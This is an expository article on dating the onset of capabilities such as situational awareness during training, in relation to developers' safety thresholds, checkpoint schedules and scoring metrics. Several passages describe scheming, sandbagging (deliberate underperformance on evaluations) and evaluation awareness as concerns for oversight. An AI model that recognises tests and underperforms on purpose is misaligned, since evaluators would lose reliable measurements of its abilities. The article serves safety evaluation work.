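# Detecting when a capability appears in training, near an evaluation threshold

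## Checkpoints, evaluation thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

Detecting the onset of a capability means finding the point in an AI model's training when it first becomes able to do something, such as recognize that it is being tested or plan around what an opponent will do. Developers look for these points because some of their safety measures begin only when a model's ability passes a set threshold. They can't observe ability directly, so they estimate it from test scores. Every score has some error, and near the threshold an error of a few points can change whether the model appears to have passed it.

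### Training runs, checkpoints and scores

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step many times. In post-training, developers then train the model further on example conversations and on tasks that earn a reward (reinforcement learning). The whole process is called a training run.

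The training program saves a copy of the model's parameters at intervals. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is the complete model as it was at that point in training, and developers can load and test it at any time. A run of a million steps that saves a copy every 10,000 steps produces 100 checkpoints.

An evaluation set is a collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. If a checkpoint answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, its observed score is 50 percent. Its true score is the score it would get with unlimited questions of the same kind and unlimited attempts at them, so testers can only estimate it. If the true score is exactly 50 percent and testers draw each new set of 100 questions at random from the same large pool, the observed score will be between 40 and 60 percent about 96 percent of the time. An observed score of 50 percent is therefore as consistent with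 a true score of 45 percent as with one of 55 percent.

### Why situational awareness and strategic reasoning

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. Strategic reasoning is choosing actions by anticipating how other agents will respond. Safety researchers watch for both because they consider them prerequisites for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. A model would struggle to hide a goal without knowing that it has overseers and what they can see, or to choose a good moment to act without predicting their reaction. A model that lacks these abilities can't scheme, though it can still do damage by mistake, and a model that has both won't necessarily scheme. Some researchers therefore propose delaying these abilities, in the hope that training settles a model's goals before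 the model can disguise them. To tell whether an altered training run delayed the abilities, researchers need to know when they appear in an ordinary run.

Situational awareness can also make evaluations less reliable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists as a research subject "sandbagging", a model's ability and propensity to perform differently in an evaluation than under real conditions. A model can do this on purpose only if it can tell the two apart. Google now addresses the problem in its reports on individual models, such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

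### How developers write their thresholds

Large developers publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities they will watch and the measures they will take at each level. Of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, only Google sets a level for situational awareness, and none sets a separate level for strategic reasoning.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines a critical capability level as one at which a model, without countermeasures, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A tracked capability level is a lower threshold, for harm that is significant but not severe. The level for stealth and situational awareness is a tracked one. A model reaches it when its "instrumental reasoning" (working out means to an end) gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness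 here means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and stealth means the ability to circumvent basic oversight. The definition does not specify how much of either is enough.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below critical levels, to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It defines them only for critical levels, so for situational awareness the warning has to come from what Google calls early warning evaluations. These test how close a model has come to a level, but they have no preset threshold that forces a response.

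Google assesses a new frontier model in full before its first external release, and checks later checkpoints for large gains in capability, mainly at the end of a post-training run. This schedule suits release decisions, but it dates the onset of a capability only coarsely. An ability that appeared halfway through pretraining would already be present at the first test. Google is not obliged to stop training when a model reaches the tracked level, but it must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from internal use. Where it finds that risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

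Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns the automation of research. The fourth, which is closest to the subject here, covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", such that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The policy gives no scale for "moderate". The research threshold is much more exact. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In the policy's example, if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow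 81-fold in a year at double speed.

OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Most of the definitions are again verbal. The exception is Critical self-improvement, which a model can reach in one way by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Below the verbal thresholds, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests, fixed beforehand, that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework does not give the scores. An internal committee receives the results for every model the framework covers, whether or not a score has reached its indicative threshold. The committee can find that the model has reached the capability threshold,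 find that it has not, or ask for deeper study.

In one respect, OpenAI's rules affect training more directly than Google's rules for situational awareness do. A Critical capability requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards, the framework requires it to halt further development, so crossing the threshold mid-run can stop the run. OpenAI has since moved further in this direction. In August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, and in September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

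Developers generally define thresholds in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and the frameworks often used words like "severe" to set thresholds without giving a measurable condition. Anthropic's and Google's current frameworks were published after that comparison, but their passages on subterfuge and situational awareness also lack measurable conditions.

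Anthropic's argument for leaving thresholds vague is that AI is developing too fast for it to say in detail now which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a line. A number tied to an outdated test would be worse than none. Anthropic also acknowledges the drawback that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a practitioners' paper that draws its examples from cybersecurity, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) ask that a threshold be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and be easy to resolve, so that experts who see the results agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want debate about where the line lies to happen while the evaluation is being designed. Google's situational awareness level corresponds well to a threat but is hard to resolve, since two careful experts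 could read the same results and disagree about what they can rule out. Anyone who wants to monitor a training run against that level must first choose a test and a score to stand in for it.

### Late detection and false alarm

Suppose the developers set the threshold at a true score of 50 percent and raise the alarm at the first checkpoint that answers at least 50 of 100 questions correctly. A checkpoint with a true score of 45 percent will set off a false alarm about 18 percent of the time. A checkpoint with a true score of 55 percent will fail to set off the alarm about 13 percent of the time, and if no earlier checkpoint has set it off either, the developers will detect the crossing late. The detection delay is the training time between the true crossing and the alarm.

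OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision and high recall, which correspond to the same two concerns. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real crossings that raise an alarm. With a fixed set of questions, improving one usually worsens the other. Lowering the alarm level to 45 catches crossings sooner but produces many more false alarms.

The two errors cause different harms. If developers detect a capability late, training continues and staff keep using the model under safeguards meant for a weaker one. If the capability is situational awareness, the developers may also have spent that time collecting reassuring test results from a model that could recognize the tests. Gekker and colleagues describe the harms of the opposite error. An overly strict evaluation needlessly limits development and deployment, and it can also erode people's trust,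 so that they discount later warnings about real risks.

A recent case illustrates the disruption an alarm can cause, whether it is true or false. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It put the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power monitored. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the capability on September 1, 25 days after the first warning. (A two-week pause in reinforcement learning that summer had a separate cause, a security incident involving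 the AI company Hugging Face.) If the later evidence had shown that Astra lacked Critical capability, OpenAI would have accepted much of this delay and overhead unnecessarily. But if it had waited for confirmation before acting, it would have run a model with Critical capability for those 25 days without the extra controls.

If a team is trying to delay an ability, both errors distort the measured delay. Late detection in the altered run makes the delay look longer than it was, and a false alarm there makes it look shorter.

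### Random error and systematic error

The scatter between 40 and 60 in the example of 100 questions is random error. It pushes the score up as often as down, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 10,000 questions, a hundred times as many, the scatter would be a tenth as wide, so a checkpoint with a true score of 50 would land between 49 and 51 about as reliably as it landed between 40 and 60 before.

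Systematic error pushes the score the same way every time. Suppose a tenth of the questions on a 100-question test leaked into the training data with their answers, and the model memorized them. A model that can solve half of such problems would get all 10 leaked questions right and 45 of the other 90, for a score of 55 percent. If the testers expand the set to 10,000 questions and a tenth of those have leaked too, the score is still 55 percent, but the error bar is narrower and more misleading. The true score itself no longer matches the ability it is meant to measure. In a run where the score climbs one point per checkpoint, a test that reads five points high puts the onset five checkpoints too early, however many questions it contains.

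Leaked questions can also change what a test measures. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in code. If the task was in its training data, the model may write out the solution from memory, and the testers learn nothing about its ability to discover new flaws. Even if the task was left out of the training data, the model may look the flaw up online. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less like a real attack.

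Other systematic errors push the score down. The main one is weak elicitation, which means that the testers' prompting, tools, number of attempts and fine-tuning don't bring out everything the model can do. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, at the highest settings and with its best supporting software, and still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do. Sandbagging also lowers the score, and more questions of the same kind would only give the model more chances to underperform deliberately. OpenAI proposes either finding a form of elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

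Reducing systematic error can increase random error. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This removes much of the systematic error, but the small number of questions adds a lot of random error. On 20 questions, a model with a true score of 50 percent will usually score between 30 and 70 percent. This mattered little for Astra, which did much better on the new test than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and, in separate trials run by experts, found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. But 20 questions would be far too few to tell which side of a threshold a checkpoint was on if its true score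 was only a few points away.

A constant bias does less harm in a comparison of two runs. If the same test scores both runs five points too low, and the scores climb at a similar rate, both onsets appear late by about the same amount and the difference between them changes little. Random errors in the two dates combine instead of cancelling, so the difference is less certain than either date alone.

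## Defining the onset before measuring it

The onset of a capability is the point in training when the model first meets a criterion fixed in advance. Researchers use different criteria, which can put the onset tens of thousands of steps apart for the same scores. A team that wants to compare two training runs, or to raise an alarm at a threshold, has to choose its criterion before it looks at the scores.

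### The definitions in use

The checkpoint saved at step t has an observed score s(t). The simplest definition of onset is the first crossing, which is the earliest t at which s(t) ≥ θ, where θ is a fixed level such as 50 percent. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this definition in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* to date the onset of 91 small tasks, such as copying a string or forming a plural, in public language models.

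A single lucky score can produce a first crossing, so some researchers add a persistence rule. The onset is then the earliest t at which the score reaches θ and stays at or above it for the next k − 1 checkpoints. Billa (*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, 2026) trained small models on tasks like sorting and multiplication and required 50 percent accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints (k = 3).

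Other definitions use the shape of the curve instead of a level. The steepest slope is the pair of neighboring checkpoints between which the score rises fastest, often after smoothing. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked for the sharpest bend, which is the t that maximizes

[s(t + Δ) − s(t)] − [s(t) − s(t − Δ)]

for a chosen distance Δ. Later work sometimes describes this as the steepest slope, but it marks the point where the rise accelerates most, which comes earlier. On a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve from 0 to 100, the sharpest bend falls at a score of 21 and the steepest slope at 50.

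Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted three connected straight lines to each curve, for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the plateau. They took the point where the first two lines meet as the onset. The fit returns such a point even for a curve that never really rises, so they first had to exclude the runs in which nothing emerged.

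The last definition applies to one question at a time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines onset as the earliest point t in training at which the model's most likely answer to the question x is the correct answer y* (argmax p_t(y | x) = y*).

### One run, many dates

A hypothetical training run has 120,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 10,000. Each test question has ten answer options, so guessing scores about 10 percent.

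| Step (thousands) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 24 | 40 | 52 | 47 | 55 | 66 | 68 | 67 |

Suppose also that the model's most likely answer to question A is correct from step 40,000 on, and to question B from step 100,000 on. The definitions then give these dates:

| Definition | Onset (step) | When the team can know it |
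|---|---|---|
| First score of at least 50 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| At least 50, twice in a row | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| At least 50, three times in a row | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Steepest slope | between 50,000 and 60,000 | end of run |
| Sharpest bend, Δ = 10,000 | 80,000 | end of run |
| Sharpest bend, Δ = 20,000 | 40,000 | end of run |
| First knot of a three-line fit | about 43,000 | end of run |
| Most likely answer correct, question A | 40,000 | 40,000 |
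| Most likely answer correct, question B | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The dates span 60,000 steps, half the run. Some of the differences are reasonable, because the knot marks the start of the rise, when the model is still close to guessing, whereas a crossing of 50 marks a level of performance. The sharpest bend is less reassuring, because with Δ = 10,000 the formula responds to the small dip at step 80,000, and doubling Δ moves the date back by 40,000 steps.

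The two questions differ because a test score is an average over many separate onsets. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to answer even similar questions from a single task emerged at different times in the same run, so they dated the onset for each question separately. These dates also vary between runs that differ only in their training seed. The onset date for a single question is precise, but it is weak evidence about a broad ability like situational awareness.

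The choice of definition can affect a study's conclusion as well as its dates. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzed the scores that Liu and colleagues released to test whether models agree more on the order of two tasks when one is a building block of the other. With the steepest slope as the measure, agreement was 0.07 lower for such pairs than for comparable unrelated pairs. With the area under the curve, it was 0.03 higher. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, but they had opposite signs, so a researcher who tried only one measure could have drawn a different tentative conclusion from one who tried the other. The slope results also changed with the checkpoint structure and with which models Wang left out.

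A crossing rule is the natural choice for an alarm at a threshold, because the threshold is itself a level and rules based on shape can't give a final onset while training continues, since a steeper rise may still come. Requiring persistence guards against a lucky score but delays the alarm. In the invented run, the rule of two in a row puts the onset at 90,000, but the team learns of it only at 100,000.

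### Why a fraction of the run's own maximum fails

When a test has no obvious level to aim for, one could define the onset as the first checkpoint that reaches half of the run's best score. In the invented run, the best score is 68, so the onset is step 60,000, the first checkpoint to reach 34.

Nobody can compute this onset during training, because the maximum score isn't known yet. At step 40,000 the best score so far is 13, and the first checkpoint already exceeds half of that, so the onset appears to be there. By step 60,000 the best score is 40 and the apparent onset has moved to step 50,000. The next checkpoint moves it to its final value of 60,000, but even then the team can't be sure it will stay there.

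A late outlier can also change the measured onset long after the event. If the last checkpoint had scored 90 instead of 67, the half-maximum onset would shift from step 60,000 to 70,000, and an onset set at 80 percent of the maximum would shift from 90,000 to 120,000. The model's behavior at those earlier steps would be the same. Howe (2026) reports in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that a half-maximum rule failed twice in this research program, once because of a late outlier in a public model's scores. Howe replaced the rule with fixed levels throughout.

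Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring how well pairs of models agreed on the order in which tasks emerged (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation). The average agreement was 0.86 with a fixed level of 50 percent and 0.53 with half of each model's own maximum. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a low maximum early without being able to do the task at all.

### What happens between two checkpoints

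If the score is below the threshold at step 10,000 and above it at step 20,000, we know only that the crossing happened somewhere in between, even if the test has no random error. Statisticians call this interval censoring. A midpoint estimate of 15,000 can be wrong by up to 5,000 steps in either direction. An estimate that uses the later checkpoint is always late, by up to 10,000 steps.

Comparing two runs doubles the uncertainty. Suppose an ordinary run crosses the threshold between steps 10,000 and 20,000, and a run altered to delay the capability crosses it between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The midpoints are 10,000 steps apart, but the true delay could be anything from almost zero to almost 20,000 steps.

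Medical researchers have the same problem with diseases that they can detect only at a visit. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses* examines a study of benzodiazepines and cognitive impairment in which visits were about 92 days apart. When the analysts dated each impairment to the midpoint between visits, recent use of the drugs was associated with a 47 percent higher rate of impairment (95 percent interval, 9 to 100 percent higher). When they dated it to the later visit, the increase was 21 percent and the interval included zero. Statistical methods that use the whole period between visits don't require picking a date. In one simulated setting in *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring*, such a method produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true values of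 two parameters 95 and 89 percent of the time, while intervals based on midpoints contained them less than 1 percent of the time.

*Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* recommends recording both ends of the interval for cancer scans, which is also the easiest precaution here. A run that never crosses the threshold needs similar care. Two of Billa's 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size never met the criterion, both on the hardest multiplication problems. The smallest model finished its training without learning them. The largest model's training ended at step 18,000 to save computing power, well before the steps at which other sizes had succeeded, so the correct entry for it is "not by step 18,000".

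### Spacing the checkpoints

With evenly spaced checkpoints, the uncertainty about when a capability appears is the same number of steps throughout training. With logarithmic spacing, where each checkpoint comes at a fixed multiple of the previous one, the uncertainty is a constant fraction of the training so far. If 31 checkpoints are spaced evenly between steps 100 and 100,000, the gaps are 3,330 steps, so everything learned between steps 100 and 3,430 first shows up at the same checkpoint. Logarithmic spacing over the same range starts with a gap of 26 steps but ends with one of about 20,600.

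Dating an early onset requires closely spaced early checkpoints. Billa saved one every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that, for a total of 206 over 100,000 steps. At medium difficulty, the smallest model learned to copy and to reverse strings by step 700 and to compute parity by step 900. If the 206 checkpoints had been evenly spaced, all three onsets would have been dated to step 970. Aoyama and colleagues couldn't use the public OLMo models because the first saved checkpoint came after 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of training, and the change they were looking for had probably happened by then.

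Gaps between checkpoints can also make separate events look simultaneous. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks two changes in how models attend to earlier text, using ten logarithmically spaced checkpoints per model. In one model, both changes appear at 6 billion tokens, but according to the paper, more closely spaced checkpoints might separate them.

If a capability appears late, it helps to space checkpoints evenly or to save extra ones around the expected crossing. The public Pythia models combine logarithmic and even spacing, with checkpoints at powers of 2 up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A team can also save more checkpoints than it plans to test, and later test the ones in the gap where the score crossed the threshold.

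### Searching saved checkpoints, and when the search fails

Baherwani and colleagues had 154 checkpoints for each Pythia run and used binary search to avoid testing them all. They tested the last checkpoint first and, if it answered correctly, tested one in the middle. If that one was also correct, they searched the earlier half for the onset; otherwise, they searched the later half. Repeating this takes about eight tests to find two neighboring checkpoints, the earlier one wrong and the later one right. They took the midpoint between the two as the onset.

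This works only if the model never loses the ability once it has it. Baherwani and colleagues stated that assumption and checked that it held for their tasks, but it doesn't hold in the invented run. After a failure at step 60,000 and a pass at 90,000, the next test could be at 70,000 or 80,000, since both are equally close to the midpoint. Testing 70,000, which passes, puts the onset at 70,000, while testing 80,000, which fails, puts it at 90,000. With reversals, the search still finds a place where a failure comes just before a pass, but there may be several such places. If the capability has faded by the last checkpoint, the search finds no onset.

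Such losses are common, particularly in post-training. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) tests 100 checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run, always taking the model's most likely output so that random sampling can't explain the changes. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks had been solved by at least three checkpoints during the run. In *ACLArena* (2026), a model trained on one kind of task after another scored 45.2 on a search test after its search stage, 14.6 after the next stage, and 33.5 at the end. If the threshold were 40, a team that tested only the final model would conclude that the model had never crossed it. Losses also occur in pretraining. Howe found that, late in its run, the smallest Pythia model partly lost its ability to continue repeated patterns.

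A model's score can fall even if it still has the ability. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) scores a coding model at steps 350 and 500 on the same tasks, which were removed from training between the two steps, and finds a drop of about ten points. Part of the drop came from attempts that ended in badly formed or cut-off output, which rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200 on one set of tasks. Better elicitation might recover some of that loss.

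A sensible rule is to record the first sustained crossing as the onset and any later sustained fall below the threshold as a separate event. The fall shouldn't erase the onset, because the earlier checkpoint is still a working model that somebody could run, and further training may bring the ability back. For a safety decision, a team should treat the capability as present until tests with strong elicitation fail to find it. Before trusting a binary search, the team should test a coarse grid of checkpoints across the whole run, which will reveal long reversals but not brief ones.

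### What to fix in writing

Someone who has already seen the invented run's scores can defend almost any onset between 40,000 and 100,000. If they also hope to show that an intervention delayed a capability, their choice of definition alone could produce the entire apparent delay. Writing down the criterion beforehand (preregistration) prevents them from choosing it to fit the scores.

The definition of onset should start with a metric and the level it must reach. In Billa's runs, a score based on the probability of the correct answer crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50 percent. The level should be absolute and clearly above guessing. The persistence rule should specify how many checkpoints must stay at that level and which of them dates the onset. Elicitation has to stay the same across checkpoints, or a better prompt introduced halfway through the run will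 look like an onset. The prompt must also suit the early checkpoints, or the test will date the model's ability to follow the answer format rather than the capability itself.

The checkpoint schedule should list the checkpoints to be tested and the unit of training time. Aoyama and colleagues found that with larger batches (more text per update), the onset they measured came earlier when they counted updates and later when they counted tokens.

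Howe committed each rule to a public code repository before collecting the data it would apply to, so readers could see that the rule changed and why. This didn't prevent a bad choice, since the half-maximum rule was also fixed in advance. The repository was Howe's own, so the safeguard is weaker than registration with a third party.

For the invented run, the full entry could read: "Onset is the first checkpoint with at least 50 percent accuracy on the fixed question set, provided the next checkpoint also reaches 50 percent. The prompt includes five worked examples. The model has no tools and one attempt per question, and we take only its most likely answer. We save a checkpoint every 10,000 steps and test all of them. We report the onset as the interval from the previous checkpoint to the onset checkpoint. If two consecutive checkpoints later fall below 50 percent, we report that separately."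 Under that rule, the onset lies between steps 80,000 and 90,000.

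## Choosing the metric: is sudden emergence an artifact of scoring?

Any criterion for when a capability appears depends on a metric, and the same models can show a sudden jump under one metric and steady progress under another. Researchers have mostly debated this by comparing models of different sizes, asking whether large models gain abilities that small ones show no sign of. The choice of metric matters equally when comparing successive checkpoints of one model, and it affects how much warning a monitor can give.

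### The claim that abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't. Performance stays near random guessing until models reach some critical size, then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

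The examples of sudden emergence came from published results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did the same until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 failed even at its full 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had suggested.

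If dangerous abilities behave this way, tests of small models or early checkpoints give no warning of them. But Wei and colleagues also raised an objection, which others later developed, that gradual improvement can look like a jump when a long answer counts only if every part is right. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near the guessing level. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation because some multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers, also showed jumps.

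### How exact scoring bends a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a mathematical model. It starts from the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose this loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law with constants c > 0 and α < 0:

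loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The probability of getting a token right is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which climbs smoothly toward 1. Now suppose an answer has L tokens and scores a point only if all of them are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

accuracy(N) = p(N)^L

An alternative metric is the token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The power law is only an illustration; the argument requires p to rise smoothly with model size or training time.

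For answers of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Per-token accuracy (p) | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score (p^10) | Chance that a 100-question test shows zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% | below 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% | below 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | below 0.01% |

For a ten-token answer, the exact-match score gains 11 points as per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, then 49 points as it rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The per-token accuracy needed to reach a given score also depends on the length of the answer. An exact-match score of 50 percent requires a per-token accuracy of 0.87 for five tokens, 0.93 for ten and 0.97 for twenty, so the same skill can appear to emerge at different checkpoints on two tests just because one has longer answers.

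The table shows separate effects from the nonlinear scoring, which bends the true curve, and from the small number of questions. A 100-question test can report only whole percentages, so a model with a true score of 0.6 percent will score 0 more often than not. A tester who sees a row of zeros followed by 11 and 35 percent will think the ability appeared suddenly.

Adding questions fixes only the second problem. About 500 would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer at p = 0.60, but even with a million questions the exact-match score would climb slowly and then steeply as p rises. Counting correct tokens helps with both problems, because that score rises linearly with p and 100 answers supply 1,000 tokens, about 600 of them correct at p = 0.60.

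Multiple-choice scoring is discontinuous in a different way. On a question with two options, a model scores 0 while its probability for the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.49, then scores 1 at 0.51. The average over a test jumps only if the model crosses 0.5 on many questions at about the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, adds that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold in the combined score even when each group's curve is smoother.

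### The evidence for the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their mathematical model on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved fairly steadily. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Exact-match scores also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

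This is good evidence that scoring produced much of the apparent jump in these two tasks. It is weaker evidence that the underlying progress was smooth, because there were only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. A sudden change between the two largest models would look like a straight line on the plot.

Next, they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which others had reported many emergent abilities. If the abilities were properties of the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. They searched for emergent abilities with a score that divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical change in results between neighboring model sizes. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that a researcher had annotated by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice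 grade accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability. The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics.

For LaMDA, they could rescore the same outputs with a different metric. When they switched from multiple-choice grade to the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better.

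They also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on one character at a time, but showed a jump when they had to classify several in a row correctly to earn a point. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that some emergent abilities are real.

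### Objections to the metrics

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute several of these results in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They consider edit distance a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, which is 9724, it has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* with 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, but 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. They argue that anyone can invent a smooth metric by ignoring the structure of the task, and that its smoothness is then little evidence of progress on the task.

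This warning is fair, but it doesn't make the original claim about arithmetic correct. A model that gets three of four digits right has probably learned something about column addition, even if its answer is useless in practice. Edit distance can therefore detect partial learning, though it doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic axis in the plots that show exact-match accuracy improving smoothly once there are enough test questions. They consider a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent a jump, even though it looks gradual on that axis. They are right, but Schaeffer and colleagues were claiming that the rise followed the curve their model predicted, and a logarithmic axis is a natural choice for testing that claim, since log accuracy is L × log p. The survey's stronger objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the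 match by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test.

The survey criticizes the cutoff used in the BIG-Bench analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as possibly emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would have an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The hand-annotated list doesn't depend on this cutoff, so the objection weakens the count of 5 in 39 more than the 92 percent figure.

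Scores on a few tasks jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. The survey lists modular arithmetic, the periodic table, phonetic transcription and translation from French to English. The translation result relied on BLEU, which gives partial credit by comparing short runs of words in the output with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is still a sharp metric, so a jump in BLEU is weak evidence of a jump in ability. Because BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one to four words, a perfect three-word translation can score zero.

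### Bends and jumps under continuous metrics

The strongest replies use continuous metrics and follow models through training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on twelve tasks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss (the average cross-entropy on the training text) instead of model size. Checkpoints with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whichever model they came from.

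On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of school math problems in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. In their formula, the improvement over guessing is zero until the loss falls below a tipping point η, and is a smooth function of the loss after that.

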